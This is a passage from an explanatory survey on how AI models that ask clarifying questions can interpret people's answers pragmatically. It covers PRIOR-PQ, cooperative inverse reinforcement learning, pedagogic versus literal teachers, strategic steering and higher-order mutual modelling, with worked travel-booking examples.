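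The way PRIOR-PQ measures information may also need revision. Warstadt and colleagues asked people how relevant various replies to polar questions were, and how likely they thought a "yes" was before and after each reply. The best predictor of the relevance ratings, ahead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the change in entropy, was a measure based on the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the reply would be if the true answer were yes than if it were no. But people sometimes rated a reply as relevant even though it hadn't changed their beliefs at all, so something else must matter too, possibly practical help. For example, if someone asks whether a wedding will be outdoors, the reply "I will be close by with an umbrella" may deal with the worry behind the question without answering it.

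People also mention purposes when they explain why an answer makes sense. Tsvilodub and colleagues showed 50 people replies like the bartender's and asked why each was reasonable. In 43% of the explanations, people referred to what the asker wanted or intended, and in 20% to features that mattered for her goal, such as being a cold drink without alcohol. In 21%, they referred only to general similarity. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this mild support for the model, because explaining a reply is not the same as producing one.

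### Replacing parts of the model with a language model

PRIOR-PQ needs a list of possible questions, replies and goals for every scene, along with utility ratings from people, so it cannot handle a conversation that nobody has prepared for. Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke therefore used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for some of this work and kept the equations to combine the results. The language model could propose goals, questions and replies, rate how well each option suited each goal, and judge whether a reply was true.

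They tested versions with more and more of these parts on the iced-tea scenes. Most matched the shares of each type of reply nearly as well as the original PRIOR-PQ, and the version that used the language model for every part was among the best. Asking GPT-4o-mini to do everything in a single prompt gave the worst results, even with a worked example of the reasoning. Dividing the task into steps helped, but some of the improvement may come from the extra computation this used.

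GPT-4o-mini's utility ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's, so a learner might not need hundreds of volunteers to rate substitutes. GPT-4o-mini was also reliable at checking a plain yes or no, but it made more mistakes with longer replies such as "No, but we have iced coffee." The versions that relied on it to check prepared lists of such replies predicted too many offers of unrelated items, like the Chardonnay.

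The goals GPT-4o-mini proposed were plausible but narrow. They mostly concerned the requested item and specific preferences about it, while 35 people who suggested reasons for the same questions often thought of social ones, such as getting the item for a friend. This matters because a model cannot infer a goal that is missing from its list, as with the traveller's fear of flying. The proposed replies were also repetitive, with several mentioning the same substitute, so the researchers added "nothing else" and "everything" to the list of replies by hand.

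The results also raise doubts about how much the inferred goal contributes. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely someone was to ask the question, with the person's goal in one version and without it in another. The version without the goal tended to predict similar and unrelated offers at more even rates, as the theory suggests it should, because telling the two apart depends on knowing the asker's goal. But the difference was small. With an open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, leaving out the goal improved the fit. Qwen also had trouble following the required format, and the researchers could not report results for the version that used Qwen throughout.

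### What a literal answer model misreads

All of these experiments asked people about facts, such as a price or what a bar has in stock, rather than about their own preferences. Applying the results to preference elicitation is an extrapolation, but a plausible one, because a traveller who answers a question about her wishes also has to guess what the assistant will do with the answer.

The simplest mistake is to ignore anything in the answer that goes beyond the question. Suppose the assistant asks whether price matters most and the traveller says, "No, and I have to be there by six." With the 90% accuracy assumed earlier, the probability of mattering most after a no is 0.1 for price and 0.45 each for speed and emissions. The train then averages 5.75 and the flight 5, so the assistant books the train. But suppose 40% of travellers who care most about speed would add such a remark, compared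 with 5% of the others. Taking the remark into account raises the probability that speed matters most to 0.87. The flight then averages 8.0 and the train 2.9.

A learner can also draw the wrong conclusion from the extra information. Suppose the assistant asks, "Would you take the overnight bus?" and the traveller replies, "No, but the 7 a.m. train would work." She may like early trains, or she may have guessed that the assistant is looking for something cheap and offered the cheapest trip she could tolerate, as the bartender offered the best substitute for iced tea.

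Suppose half of all travellers prefer the 7 a.m. train and half prefer to leave at ten. If people name their favourite, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second might name the early train. If they name the best substitute for a cheap bus, the figures might be 90% and 70%.

| How the assistant interprets the reply | Probability that she likes the 7 a.m. train best |
|---|---|
| She named her favourite | 0.90 |
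| She named a substitute for the bus | 0.56 |
| Either is equally likely | 0.69 |

An assistant that always assumes the first interpretation may keep booking early trains for someone who dislikes them. To avoid this, it needs a model of the traveller that includes what the traveller thinks the assistant is trying to do. Assuming everyone is pragmatic would cause the opposite error with people who answer literally or guess the wrong purpose. The mixed behaviour in Hawkins and colleagues' pilot favours the third row, with the assistant adjusting the weights as it learns how a particular person answers.

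People sometimes answer yes to a "Would you mind?" question when they apparently mean that they don't mind. When Clark's caller asked merchants whether they would mind telling her their closing time, seven responded to the literal question, and six of them said some form of yes. In an informal test on the Stanford campus, students asked other students, "Would you mind telling me the time?" Of the 63 who responded to the literal question, 37 said yes. Taken literally, a yes meant that they would mind. Clark's preferred explanation is that they heard the question as "Will you tell me?" A learner that asked "Would you mind an early start?" and took a yes literally could record the opposite of what the person meant.

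Simulated users may hide these problems. The one that Pranav and colleagues used for training was instructed to answer only what the assistant asked, so it answered literally by design. Other simulated users may volunteer too much. When Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the blanket scenes to GPT-3, an early language model, it listed every available item in 42% of its replies, while people did so in 3%. Giving GPT-3 an example that explained the reasoning reduced its rate to 9%. Newer models may do better. Developers can check by comparing how often the simulated user and real people volunteer information, and which information they choose.

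The learner can also make its purpose easier to guess. Clark's caller changed the merchants' answers with a single opening sentence. If the assistant first says it is choosing between this train and this flight, the traveller has less reason to suspect that her answer to a question about price will lead it to book her on the overnight bus.

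## People who answer in order to teach

A person who knows that a learner updates its belief after every answer can choose her answer for its effect on that belief, and the most useful answer is sometimes untrue.

Suppose the trip assistant can ask only "Do emissions matter most?" and assumes every answer is true. It must also book a hotel, which can be cheap, central or low-emission. Each traveller values the hotel that matches her main concern at 6 and either of the others at 4.

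If a traveller cares most about price and truthfully says no, the assistant assigns price a probability of 2/3 and speed 1/3. It books the flight and the cheap hotel, which are worth 5 + 6 = 11 to her. If she falsely says yes, it books the train and the low-emission hotel, which are worth 8 + 4 = 12. The false answer gets her a better trip, but it leaves the assistant certain of something untrue, so the assistant books the wrong hotel.

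An assistant that anticipates this can learn more from the same answer. It infers that everyone who prefers the train will say yes, whether they care about price or emissions, and that only travellers who care most about speed will say no. After a yes, it raises the probability that she cares most about price from 0.5 to 2/3, which is closer to the truth, and books the train and the cheap hotel, which are worth 8 + 6 = 14 to her.

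Researchers call a person *pedagogic* if she chooses answers or actions to teach the learner, and *literal* if she does not consider what the learner will conclude. A *literal learner* assumes people are literal, and a *teaching-aware learner* assumes they are pedagogic. The table gives the value of the whole trip for each pairing of person and learner, averaged over all travellers.

| | Literal learner | Teaching-aware learner |
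|---|---|---|
| Literal traveller | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Pedagogic traveller | 13.0 | 14.0 |

The worst pairing is a teaching-aware learner with a literal traveller. If the traveller cares most about price and truthfully says no, the learner becomes certain that she cares most about speed and gets both bookings wrong.

### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced assistance games, described earlier, under the name CIRL. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, assuming that she acts as if no robot were watching. In CIRL, the person and the robot are players in the same game. The game begins with a starting situation and a reward function drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the person sees the reward function. At each step both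 players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, they have an incentive to teach and learn without being told to. A better-informed robot earns more of that reward, so the human benefits from teaching. The robot benefits from interpreting her actions as teaching because it gets the right posterior from Bayes' rule only if it uses the policy she actually follows.

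In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so a staple is worth slightly more than a paperclip.

| What the human makes | Value of her items | What a literal robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
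|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Her best policy is to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even if those demonstrations aren't the best way to do the task.

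The best pair of policies also requires the players to agree in advance on what each action means. A traveller and an assistant who both understood yes as "book the flight" would average 14 too, but would do badly if only one of them used this code. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, give the example of a person with a red and a blue button who wants a robot to fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing blue to ask for the red object works if both expect it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but the theory doesn't explain how a robot would find it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study players who have no shared language at first and learn to communicate by observing each other over many rounds.

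*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that CIRL leaves out much of the difficulty. Designers must still specify a prior over reward functions, even though they no longer specify the reward function itself. An efficient solution to the CIRL problem might also be for the human to send the robot the reward function's parameters in code, after which both could use ordinary reinforcement learning. People cannot do this, so a central problem is still how they can communicate what they want.

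### Solving small games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a single planner could solve the game as a POMDP. The planner chooses the robot's action and a rule that assigns the human an action for each possible objective. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With three actions for each player and six objectives, there are 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 rules, so with the robot's three actions the planner has 2,187 options at every step.

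Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing these rules. A Bellman update is one backward step of the recursion used earlier to plan questions. When the planner works backwards, it already knows how the robot's plan will respond to each human action. The human knows her objective, so the planner can calculate her best action directly:

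value of a plan = reward now + γ × the highest value, over human actions, of the robot's response to that action

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and the planner averages over any chance events. It does this calculation for each objective and then only has to compare the robot's three actions, and the result is still optimal. Replacing the human's best action with the logistic model extends the method to people who make mistakes.

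They tested this on a cooking task in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the person wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six in 0.3 seconds. These games are tiny compared with the Minecraft game described earlier, which Laidlaw and colleagues solved only approximately. Their assistant learned to apply a correction beyond the block the player changed. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too tall, it removed the others at that height.

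In one solution to the cooking game, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. If she wants soup, she starts with the tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, because bread or meat could be for either meal. Waiting would be wasteful if she were cooking alone, but a robot that expects teaching can infer that she wants a sandwich, since she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup.

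Fisac and colleagues allow for a person who teaches imperfectly. She chooses actions according to the logistic model, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × Q), and the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Q is the result the pair can expect if she takes a given action, given her objective and what the robot believes. Q depends on the robot's new belief, which depends on the probabilities of her actions, which depend on Q. The solution is a set of values that satisfies all these relationships at once, so the person and the robot each model the other accurately.

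The table shows how often simulated pairs cooked the right meal when there were four recipes.

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal person and literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic person and teaching-aware robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

This comparison changes the person and the robot together, so it doesn't show which change caused the improvement. Malik and colleagues tested mismatched pairs in a similar game and found that the person mattered far more than the robot. Averaged over four robots, pairs succeeded 94% of the time with a pedagogic person who made no mistakes and 70% with a literal one. Averaged over four kinds of simulated person, two teaching-aware robots each succeeded 77% of the time, and a literal robot that expected no mistakes succeeded 76%.

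Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked with a teaching-aware robot and a literal one, knowing which was which. The teaching-aware robot was significantly more successful with five recipes, but not with two, three or four. Ten people preferred it. Many said they behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

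### Teaching a learner that chooses its questions

In these games, people can choose what to demonstrate. A person answering clarifying questions has less freedom, because the learner decides what to ask about. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) shows that the person can still teach by using each answer to influence the next question.

In one example, a learner is looking for the best of ten options, arranged in a row so that similar options are near each other. It first asks about option 6. A truthful person would almost certainly say no, since this option has only a 6% chance of being good. But the best options are nearby, and a yes would make the learner more likely to ask about them next, so a person who plans one question ahead says yes.

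The paper models this person with the logistic formula, using the expected quality of the next option as the utility. How good the current option really is affects her answer only through its effect on the expected quality of the next one. A teaching-aware learner can use this model to work out what she wants. The model is nested because the learner models a person who expects a literal learner.

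A teaching-aware learner can need far fewer questions than a literal one. Suppose a person wants the learner to choose the better of two unrelated options. A literal learner has to ask about each option several times, because even the better one sometimes gets a no. If the person always answers yes for the better option and no for the other, a teaching-aware learner needs only one answer about either option.

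In simulated searches for a target word among 100, planned answers helped a literal learner, and helped a teaching-aware one even more. But the teaching-aware learner did markedly worse when the answers were simply truthful. Peltola and colleagues therefore added a learner that considers both possibilities:

P(answer) = (1 − α) × P(answer if literal) + α × P(answer if teaching)

The learner estimates α, the weight on teaching, as it goes along. With either kind of simulated person, it did about as well as a learner that had the right model from the start.

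Ten university students and researchers then took part in a version with 20 words. Participants knew the target word and answered up to 15 questions about whether other words were relevant to it. They were asked to help the system find the target as fast as possible and could win a cinema ticket for doing so. Each person helped both a literal learner and the mixed learner find every word, without knowing which was which. The mixed learner asked about more relevant words on average, and its lead was statistically significant after 12 questions. The study did not include a learner that always expected teaching, so it cannot show how one would have done with real people.

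Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, measured how far people depart from the truth. They define *steering* as giving feedback that differs from the true value in order to influence a system. For example, someone may "like" a film she didn't enjoy so that she gets more fantasy recommendations.

The 21 participants helped a program find the highest point of a curve. Only the participants could see the curve. The program repeatedly picked a position and asked how high the curve was there, and participants could report any height. The program treated every answer as true and tended to choose positions where its estimate was high or very uncertain, so an exaggerated answer could draw it towards an unexplored peak. The score was the true height of the best position the program had asked about, so exaggeration could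 not raise it directly.

People scored significantly higher than the same program did with truthful answers, and their scores rose faster. Their answers averaged 19.7 on a scale from 0 (truthful) to 100 (the greatest distortion the screen allowed). Moderate distortion was associated with the best scores. Two people scored lower than the program did with truthful answers. One said they hadn't understood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see what would happen.

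These were good conditions for steering. Eighteen of the 21 participants had a technical background, and the screen showed the true curve and the program's current estimate. In a small pilot that didn't show the estimate or the history of answers, people steered much worse. A traveller usually sees neither an assistant's estimate of her preferences nor a graph of the preferences themselves, so she may try to steer and get it wrong.

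### The cost of wrongly expecting teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse: taking a pedagogic person literally or expecting a literal person to teach. They prove that expecting teaching from a literal person never gives a better result than taking a pedagogic person literally. The proof compares four pairs:

pedagogic person, teaching-aware learner ≥ pedagogic person, literal learner ≥ literal person, literal learner ≥ literal person, teaching-aware learner

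The first and last steps hold because each learner responds optimally to the person it assumes. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person chooses her behaviour to do better with a literal learner than a literal person would. The trip example follows this order, with values of 14, 13, 12.5 and 11.5.

One of the paper's examples shows how the two mistakes differ. A robot watches someone walk to a destination to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot assigns a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden, while a teaching-aware robot is certain of it. The literal robot is too cautious if the person is pedagogic, and the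 teaching-aware robot is overconfident if the person is literal.

A designer cannot choose a learner from the ranking alone, because its middle step compares different people. In the trip example, switching from a literal to a teaching-aware learner gains 1 with a pedagogic traveller and loses 1 with a literal one, so the switch is worthwhile if more than half of travellers teach. The literal learner has the better worst case, but the designer also needs to know how people behave.

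Milli and Dragan used data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), which models a teacher as someone who favours demonstrations that would lead a literal observer to the right reward function. Sixty people moved through a grid of tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some played only for their own score, while others knew that another person would learn from their path and earned a bonus based on how well that person did.

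As the proof predicts, a teaching-aware learner did significantly worse with people playing for themselves than a literal learner did with people trying to teach. The literal learner also did slightly better than the teaching-aware learner with people trying to teach, which the proof does not predict, though this difference was not statistically significant. The teaching-aware learner did better with simulated people who followed the teaching model exactly, so its weaker results with real people came from how they differed from the model.

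One difference was that some people in the teaching group didn't teach. The teaching model fitted only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the teaching-aware learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The teaching-aware learner was still ahead in the simulation, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

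### Possible remedies

The obvious remedy is to have the learner estimate how pedagogic each person is. This worked in Peltola and colleagues' experiments, but Milli and Dragan found that a learner with a mixed model was no better at inferring the reward function, even though the model predicted people's actions much more accurately. These results are compatible because Peltola and colleagues' simulated people always fitted one of the two models in the mixture, and their study with real people compared the mixed learner only with a literal one, which may have been a poor match for people trying to steer it.

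Milli and Dragan also show that a model can be better at predicting people's answers but worse for inferring what they want, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments with biased planners. In an example adapted from Milli and Dragan, an assistant starts by assuming that each traveller is equally likely to care most about speed or price. Nine travellers then say which trip they want.

| | Says "flight" | Says "train" | Says "bus" |
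|---|---|---|---|
| Three travellers who care most about speed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six travellers who care most about price | 0 | 2 | 4 |

An answer model that matches these frequencies exactly gives "train" a probability of 1/3 for both groups, so the answer leaves the assistant undecided. A model that wrongly raises this to 2/3 for the price group predicts the answers less well. But an assistant that uses it and hears "train" assigns price a probability of 2/3, which is the true share among the travellers who said it. This inference is better only because the model's error offsets an error in the assistant's prior, which treats the two groups as equally likely although twice as many travellers care about price as about speed. With a correct prior, the accurate model would do better. In practice, both the prior and the model are usually imperfect, so designers should test how well a learner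 infers known objectives, not only how well it predicts answers.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defends teaching-aware robots on different grounds. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and each has one block left to place. If the person wants shape A, she has to put her block at the side. For shape B, she can put it at the side or on top. If a literal robot has a prior of *b* for A and she chooses the side, its posterior for A is at most 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*), however reliable it assumes she is. With a prior of 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the robot completes shape B, and the person can't get shape A wherever she puts her block.

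A teaching-aware robot interprets the side placement as a request for A, because it assumes that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion. The paper argues that this gives the person more control even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate. But a literal person who wants B will choose the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. People who know what their actions will convey can correct the robot more easily, but it also responds to signals that other people didn't mean to send.

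Milli and Dragan suggest making learners easier to teach instead of relying on stronger assumptions about teachers. People often misjudge what a learner is doing. *Grounding Insight* (2026) examined 816 comments from people watching a robot learn and found that viewers often mistook its exploration for random behaviour or a failure to learn. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a puzzle game. A language model compared what each person said they were trying to teach with how the robot learned, and gave them feedback on any mismatch. This worked significantly better than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback.

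The learner can also consider what people think it knows. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), people taught a learner more informatively when it did this in giving feedback. They rated its feedback as the most useful, but weren't necessarily aware that they were teaching it better.

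## Questions that show the person what the learner believes

A person can teach a learner efficiently only if she knows what it already believes. She usually can't see this directly, but she can infer some of it from the learner's questions. If the trip assistant asks a traveller to choose between two flights, she may conclude that it has ruled out the train. If both flights leave at dawn, she may also conclude that it thinks she likes early starts. A learner that anticipates these conclusions can choose its questions partly to show her what it believes.

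### Five levels of mutual modelling

*The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) sorts the ways a learner and a human can model each other into levels. An agent at one level models an agent at the level below, much as speakers and listeners model each other in the Rational Speech Acts framework.

| Level | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Answers according to her objective, whatever the learner believes |
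| 2 | Learner | Asks questions to get information, expecting level 1 answers |
| 3 | Human | Infers the learner's belief from its questions and answers in order to correct it |
| 4 | Learner | Chooses questions that also show the human what it believes |
| 5 | Human | Considers whether a question is meant to get information or to convey it |

The level 1 human is a literal answerer, described by P(answer | question, objective). The level 2 learner updates its belief with Bayes' rule and chooses questions according to

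P(question | belief) ∝ exp(β × expected usefulness of the answer)

where usefulness is typically information gain. Most of the learners in earlier sections are at this level.

The level 3 human uses that formula in reverse to work out what the learner believes about her objective:

P(belief | question) ∝ P(question | belief) × P(belief)

She then favours answers that will lead the learner to the truth:

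P(answer) ∝ exp(β × average of P(true objective | question, answer, belief))

The average covers all the beliefs she thinks the learner might hold. Unlike the person in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, she has to infer the learner's belief from its questions.

Suppose a traveller who cares most about price is unsure what the assistant has learned from her past bookings. She thinks it equally likely that the assistant holds its original belief or that it has ruled out price and considers speed and emissions equally likely. She also assumes that it expects truthful answers and chooses questions by information gain, with β = 5. The assistant would then ask whether speed matters most 22% of the time under the original belief and 50% of the time if it had ruled out price. Hearing that question should raise her probability that it has ruled out price from 0.5 to 0.69. She might reply,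 "No, price does," instead of just "no".

The level 4 learner anticipates this inference. The value of a question now includes

P(learner's actual belief | question)

which is the probability that a level 3 human would assign to the right belief after hearing the question. In the example, if the assistant still holds its original belief, asking about speed misleads the traveller. Asking about price would make her 99% sure that it had not ruled price out. But the speed question was the best one for choosing between the train and the flight, and the price question was worth nothing for that decision. A level 4 learner has to weigh what it will find out against what it will convey.

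The level 5 human knows that questions can serve either purpose and compares the two explanations:

Bayes factor = P(question | learner seeking information) ÷ P(question | learner conveying its belief)

Each probability is an average over the beliefs the learner might hold. A Bayes factor above 1 suggests that the learner wants the answer, and one below 1 that the question is rhetorical. For example, the assistant might ask, "You wouldn't want an overnight bus with four changes, would you?" If a learner seeking information would ask this 1% of the time and a learner conveying its belief would ask it 20% of the time, the Bayes factor is 0.05, so the traveller can stop worrying about the bus. Keurulainen and colleagues add that a level 6 learner could deliberately choose a question with an obvious answer to make sure she understood it as rhetorical.

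Some evidence suggests that even children read questions this way. *Children change their answers in response to neutral follow-up questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) models how a repeated question can change a child's belief if the asker is likely to know the right answer. *Children's shifting responses are more than what they seem*, the researchers' article in BOLD, explains that some adults readily say "correct" but avoid saying "no", so "Are you sure?" suggests that the first answer was wrong. Suppose a child is 60% sure of an answer, and the adult asks "Are you sure?" after 20% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. After hearing the question, the child should be only 25% sure.

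This reasoning depends on the asker knowing the answer. An assistant doesn't know a traveller's preferences better than she does, but she may not be sure of that, particularly if it has a record of years of her bookings.

### A car site with the wrong budget

Keurulainen and colleagues tested part of this scheme in a simulation with no human participants. A car-shopping site tries to learn what price a customer is looking for. Some customers want cheap used cars and others want luxury cars, so the site's belief has two peaks, at −3 and 3 on a normalised price scale. The site shows two cars at a time and asks which suits the customer better. The customer usually picks the car closer to her preferred price, with errors that follow the logistic model.

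The simulated customer is at level 3. She assumes that the site chooses the most informative pairs it can, so she looks for the belief that would make the pairs she has seen as informative as possible:

estimated belief = the belief with the highest total information gain over the questions so far

When the site put a 90% probability on her being in one group, five questions were enough for her to estimate its belief well. Across possible questions, information gain followed a similar pattern whether it was calculated from her estimate or from the site's true belief. When the site's probabilities for the two groups were 60% and 40%, the researchers used 20 questions. The customer could not always recover the exact belief, but she could tell where its two peaks were and that the site was uncertain which group she was in.

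In the last test, the site assigned a very high probability to the customer wanting a cheap car, but her preferred price was 2, near the luxury peak. After seeing five questions, she worked out that the site's estimate of her budget was wrong. The researchers then let her make up and answer her own comparison. A customer who had ignored the site's questions chose two cars close to her preferred price. The customer who had noticed the error compared a car at the price the site predicted with one at the price she wanted.

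A simplified version shows why the second comparison should work better. Suppose the site assigns probability 0.9 to a budget of −3 and 0.1 to a budget of 2, and a car loses one unit of utility for each unit of distance from the customer's budget.

| Comparison, with the customer choosing the dearer car | Site's probability for the true budget afterwards |
|---|---|
| Two luxury cars, priced at 1 and 2 | 0.23 |
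| A cheap car at −3 and a luxury car at 2 | 0.94 |

Keurulainen and colleagues expect the second kind of comparison to be more efficient, but they did not measure how much faster the site learned. The simulated customer also knew how the site chose its questions and what form its belief took, which a real customer would not. She could make up her own comparison too, while most sites only let people choose from what they are shown. A real shopper who kept seeing pairs of old hatchbacks might well guess what the site believed, but to correct it she would need a search box, a "neither of these" button or an assistant that understood sentences.

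### Questions that both inform and reveal

Keurulainen and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used such models in active learning, but Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) had already built a robot learner that fits the description of level 4. Their paper, *Here's What I've Learned*, starts with a robot arm that is learning to put away dishes. It has learned from earlier answers to stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. Its most informative question compares one motion that stays low and stacks the dishes with another that stays high and leaves them unstacked. The answer will show which height the person prefers, but seeing the second motion may make the person think that the robot hasn't learned to stack the dishes.

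The researchers needed a model of how people draw such conclusions. They summarise what the robot has learned by the behaviour it would now carry out. For each feature of the task, the summary has an average and a standard deviation, which is larger if the robot is less certain. For the dishes, the distance from the stack might be 0 with a deviation of 0, and the height 0.5 with a deviation of 0.3. They assume that people expect the options in a question to look like this behaviour:

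P(question | learned behaviour) ∝ exp(−squared distance between the two summaries)

A question's summary contains the same averages and deviations, calculated from the options it shows. If the robot stacks the dishes in every option, the person will tend to think it knows how to stack. If the options differ in height, she will think the robot is unsure about height.

One question shifts the person's opinion only slightly. Suppose she thinks the robot either knows how to stack or is unsure, with an average distance from the stack of 0.3 and a deviation of 0.3. A question in which one motion stacks the dishes and the other leaves them 0.6 away is about 1.2 times as likely to come from an unsure robot as from one that knows how to stack. If both motions stack the dishes, the ratio is reversed. Three questions of the same kind move her from even odds to about 63% for the possibility they favor,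 whether or not it is true.

A robot that cared only about being understood could ask useless questions. It might show two motions that both stack the dishes and both vary in height, one going from low to high and the other from high to low. This would make it clear that the robot was unsure about height, but the average height would be the same in both, so the answer would teach it nothing. Habibian and colleagues therefore combine the two aims:

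score = information gain + λ × P(learned behaviour | recent questions)

The second term is the probability that the person would assign to what the robot has learned. The designer sets λ, which determines how much weight the robot gives to revealing what it has learned. For the dishes, a good compromise is to compare a motion that stays low with one that starts high and then comes down, where both motions end by stacking the dishes. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions become more revealing.

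In simulations of a robot arm and a car, with 100 simulated users each, the combined method learned about as fast as the purely informative one and conveyed what it had learned about as well as the purely revealing one. Users found out no more about the robot's learning from informative questions than from random ones, and the robot learned no faster from revealing questions than from random ones. Users who remembered only the latest question did not understand the robot better over time, but those who remembered three did. The simulated users interpreted questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them, so the results on understanding assume that the formula correctly describes how people interpret questions.

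An online survey tested the formula on people. Fifty participants watched videos of a robot arm's questions about its height, its distance from a ball and whether it stopped above a bowl. Nobody told them what the robot knew. After each set of three questions, they rated how well it understood each preference, and they correctly gave lower ratings for the features it was less sure about. In a second survey, another 50 people did just as well whether each question conveyed all the preferences at once or only one, but the task was fairly easy with only three preferences to follow.

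The researchers then ran two small studies in which people taught a real robot arm, once with purely informative questions and once with the combined method. In the first, ten people taught it three tasks, answering eight questions for each. They thought it had learned their preferences about equally well with both methods, but found the combined method's questions easier to answer, more revealing and more focused on what the robot didn't know.

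In the second study, another ten people answered up to 12 questions per task. For one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who saw purely informative questions were unsure whether the robot had learned any of their preferences, including the two it had learned. With the combined method, they recognised that it had learned those two but not which cup to pick up.

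In the other task, participants could stop teaching once they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, nobody stopped before the twelfth, while with the combined method people stopped after about six. The robot learned no faster with the combined method, but people spent much less effort because they had a better idea of what it had learned. The study had too few participants to show much about the opposite danger, that a robot that seems competent will lead some people to stop too early.

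Some participants in these studies didn't know which part of a question to focus on. For example, they were unsure which motion to choose when one had the right height and the other stacked the dishes correctly. The researchers suggest that a question can vary several features when it is meant to show the person what the robot believes, but should vary only one when the robot needs the answer.

A learner can also state its uncertainty in words instead of relying on such inferences. Merker and colleagues' robot, described earlier, named the feature it was unsure about and asked people to focus on it. The 12 participants found the purpose of its questions significantly easier to understand as a result. They did not feel significantly better able to express what it needed to learn, perhaps because they could still only choose between two motions.

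### Modelling what a teacher thinks the learner knows

Habibian and colleagues' robot accounts for how people will interpret its questions but assumes that everyone interprets them the same way. A learner could instead estimate what each person thinks the learner knows. Psychologists call this *second-order theory of mind*, or having beliefs about what another agent believes about one's own beliefs.

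The usual mathematical framework is the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend the POMDP, used earlier to plan interviews, by adding a model of the other agent to the hidden state. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) gives a compact definition:

state at level *n* = (the world, the other agent's belief over states at level *n* − 1, the other agent's goal)

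At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the world and treats other agents as noise. At level 1, it also has beliefs about a level 0 agent's beliefs, and so on. In Keurulainen and colleagues' numbering, a learner with second-order theory of mind is at level 4. After each step, the agent predicts what the other agent did, what it saw and how that changed the other agent's beliefs.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with two agents facing two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. An agent can also listen for growls, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door, so earlier growls become worthless. An agent that treats the other as noise has to assume this could happen at any time, so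 it gives less weight to everything it has heard. An agent that models the other's beliefs can predict when the other is likely to open a door.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, May 2026) uses the I-POMDP for a learner that gives feedback to a teacher. The teacher knows a rule for sorting cards into two bins and has to convey it by placing one card at a time. The cards vary in colour, fill, number and shape, each with three possible values. For example, the rule might put red cards in the first bin and blue cards in the second, while green cards can go in either. There are 24 such rules. After each card, the learner tells the teacher something about its beliefs, such as that it is unsure whether the rule is about colour. The teacher ends the session when she thinks the learner knows the rule.

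A first-order model of the teacher would not help here, because it would describe her beliefs about the rule, which she already knows. But she can be wrong about what the learner knows, and the researchers model two biases that could mislead her.

- With the *representativeness heuristic*, people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles what they have in mind. A teacher who does this keeps placing red and blue cards because they look like the rule. She overlooks the cards that would rule out other explanations, such as a rule about shape, and overestimates how much the learner has understood.
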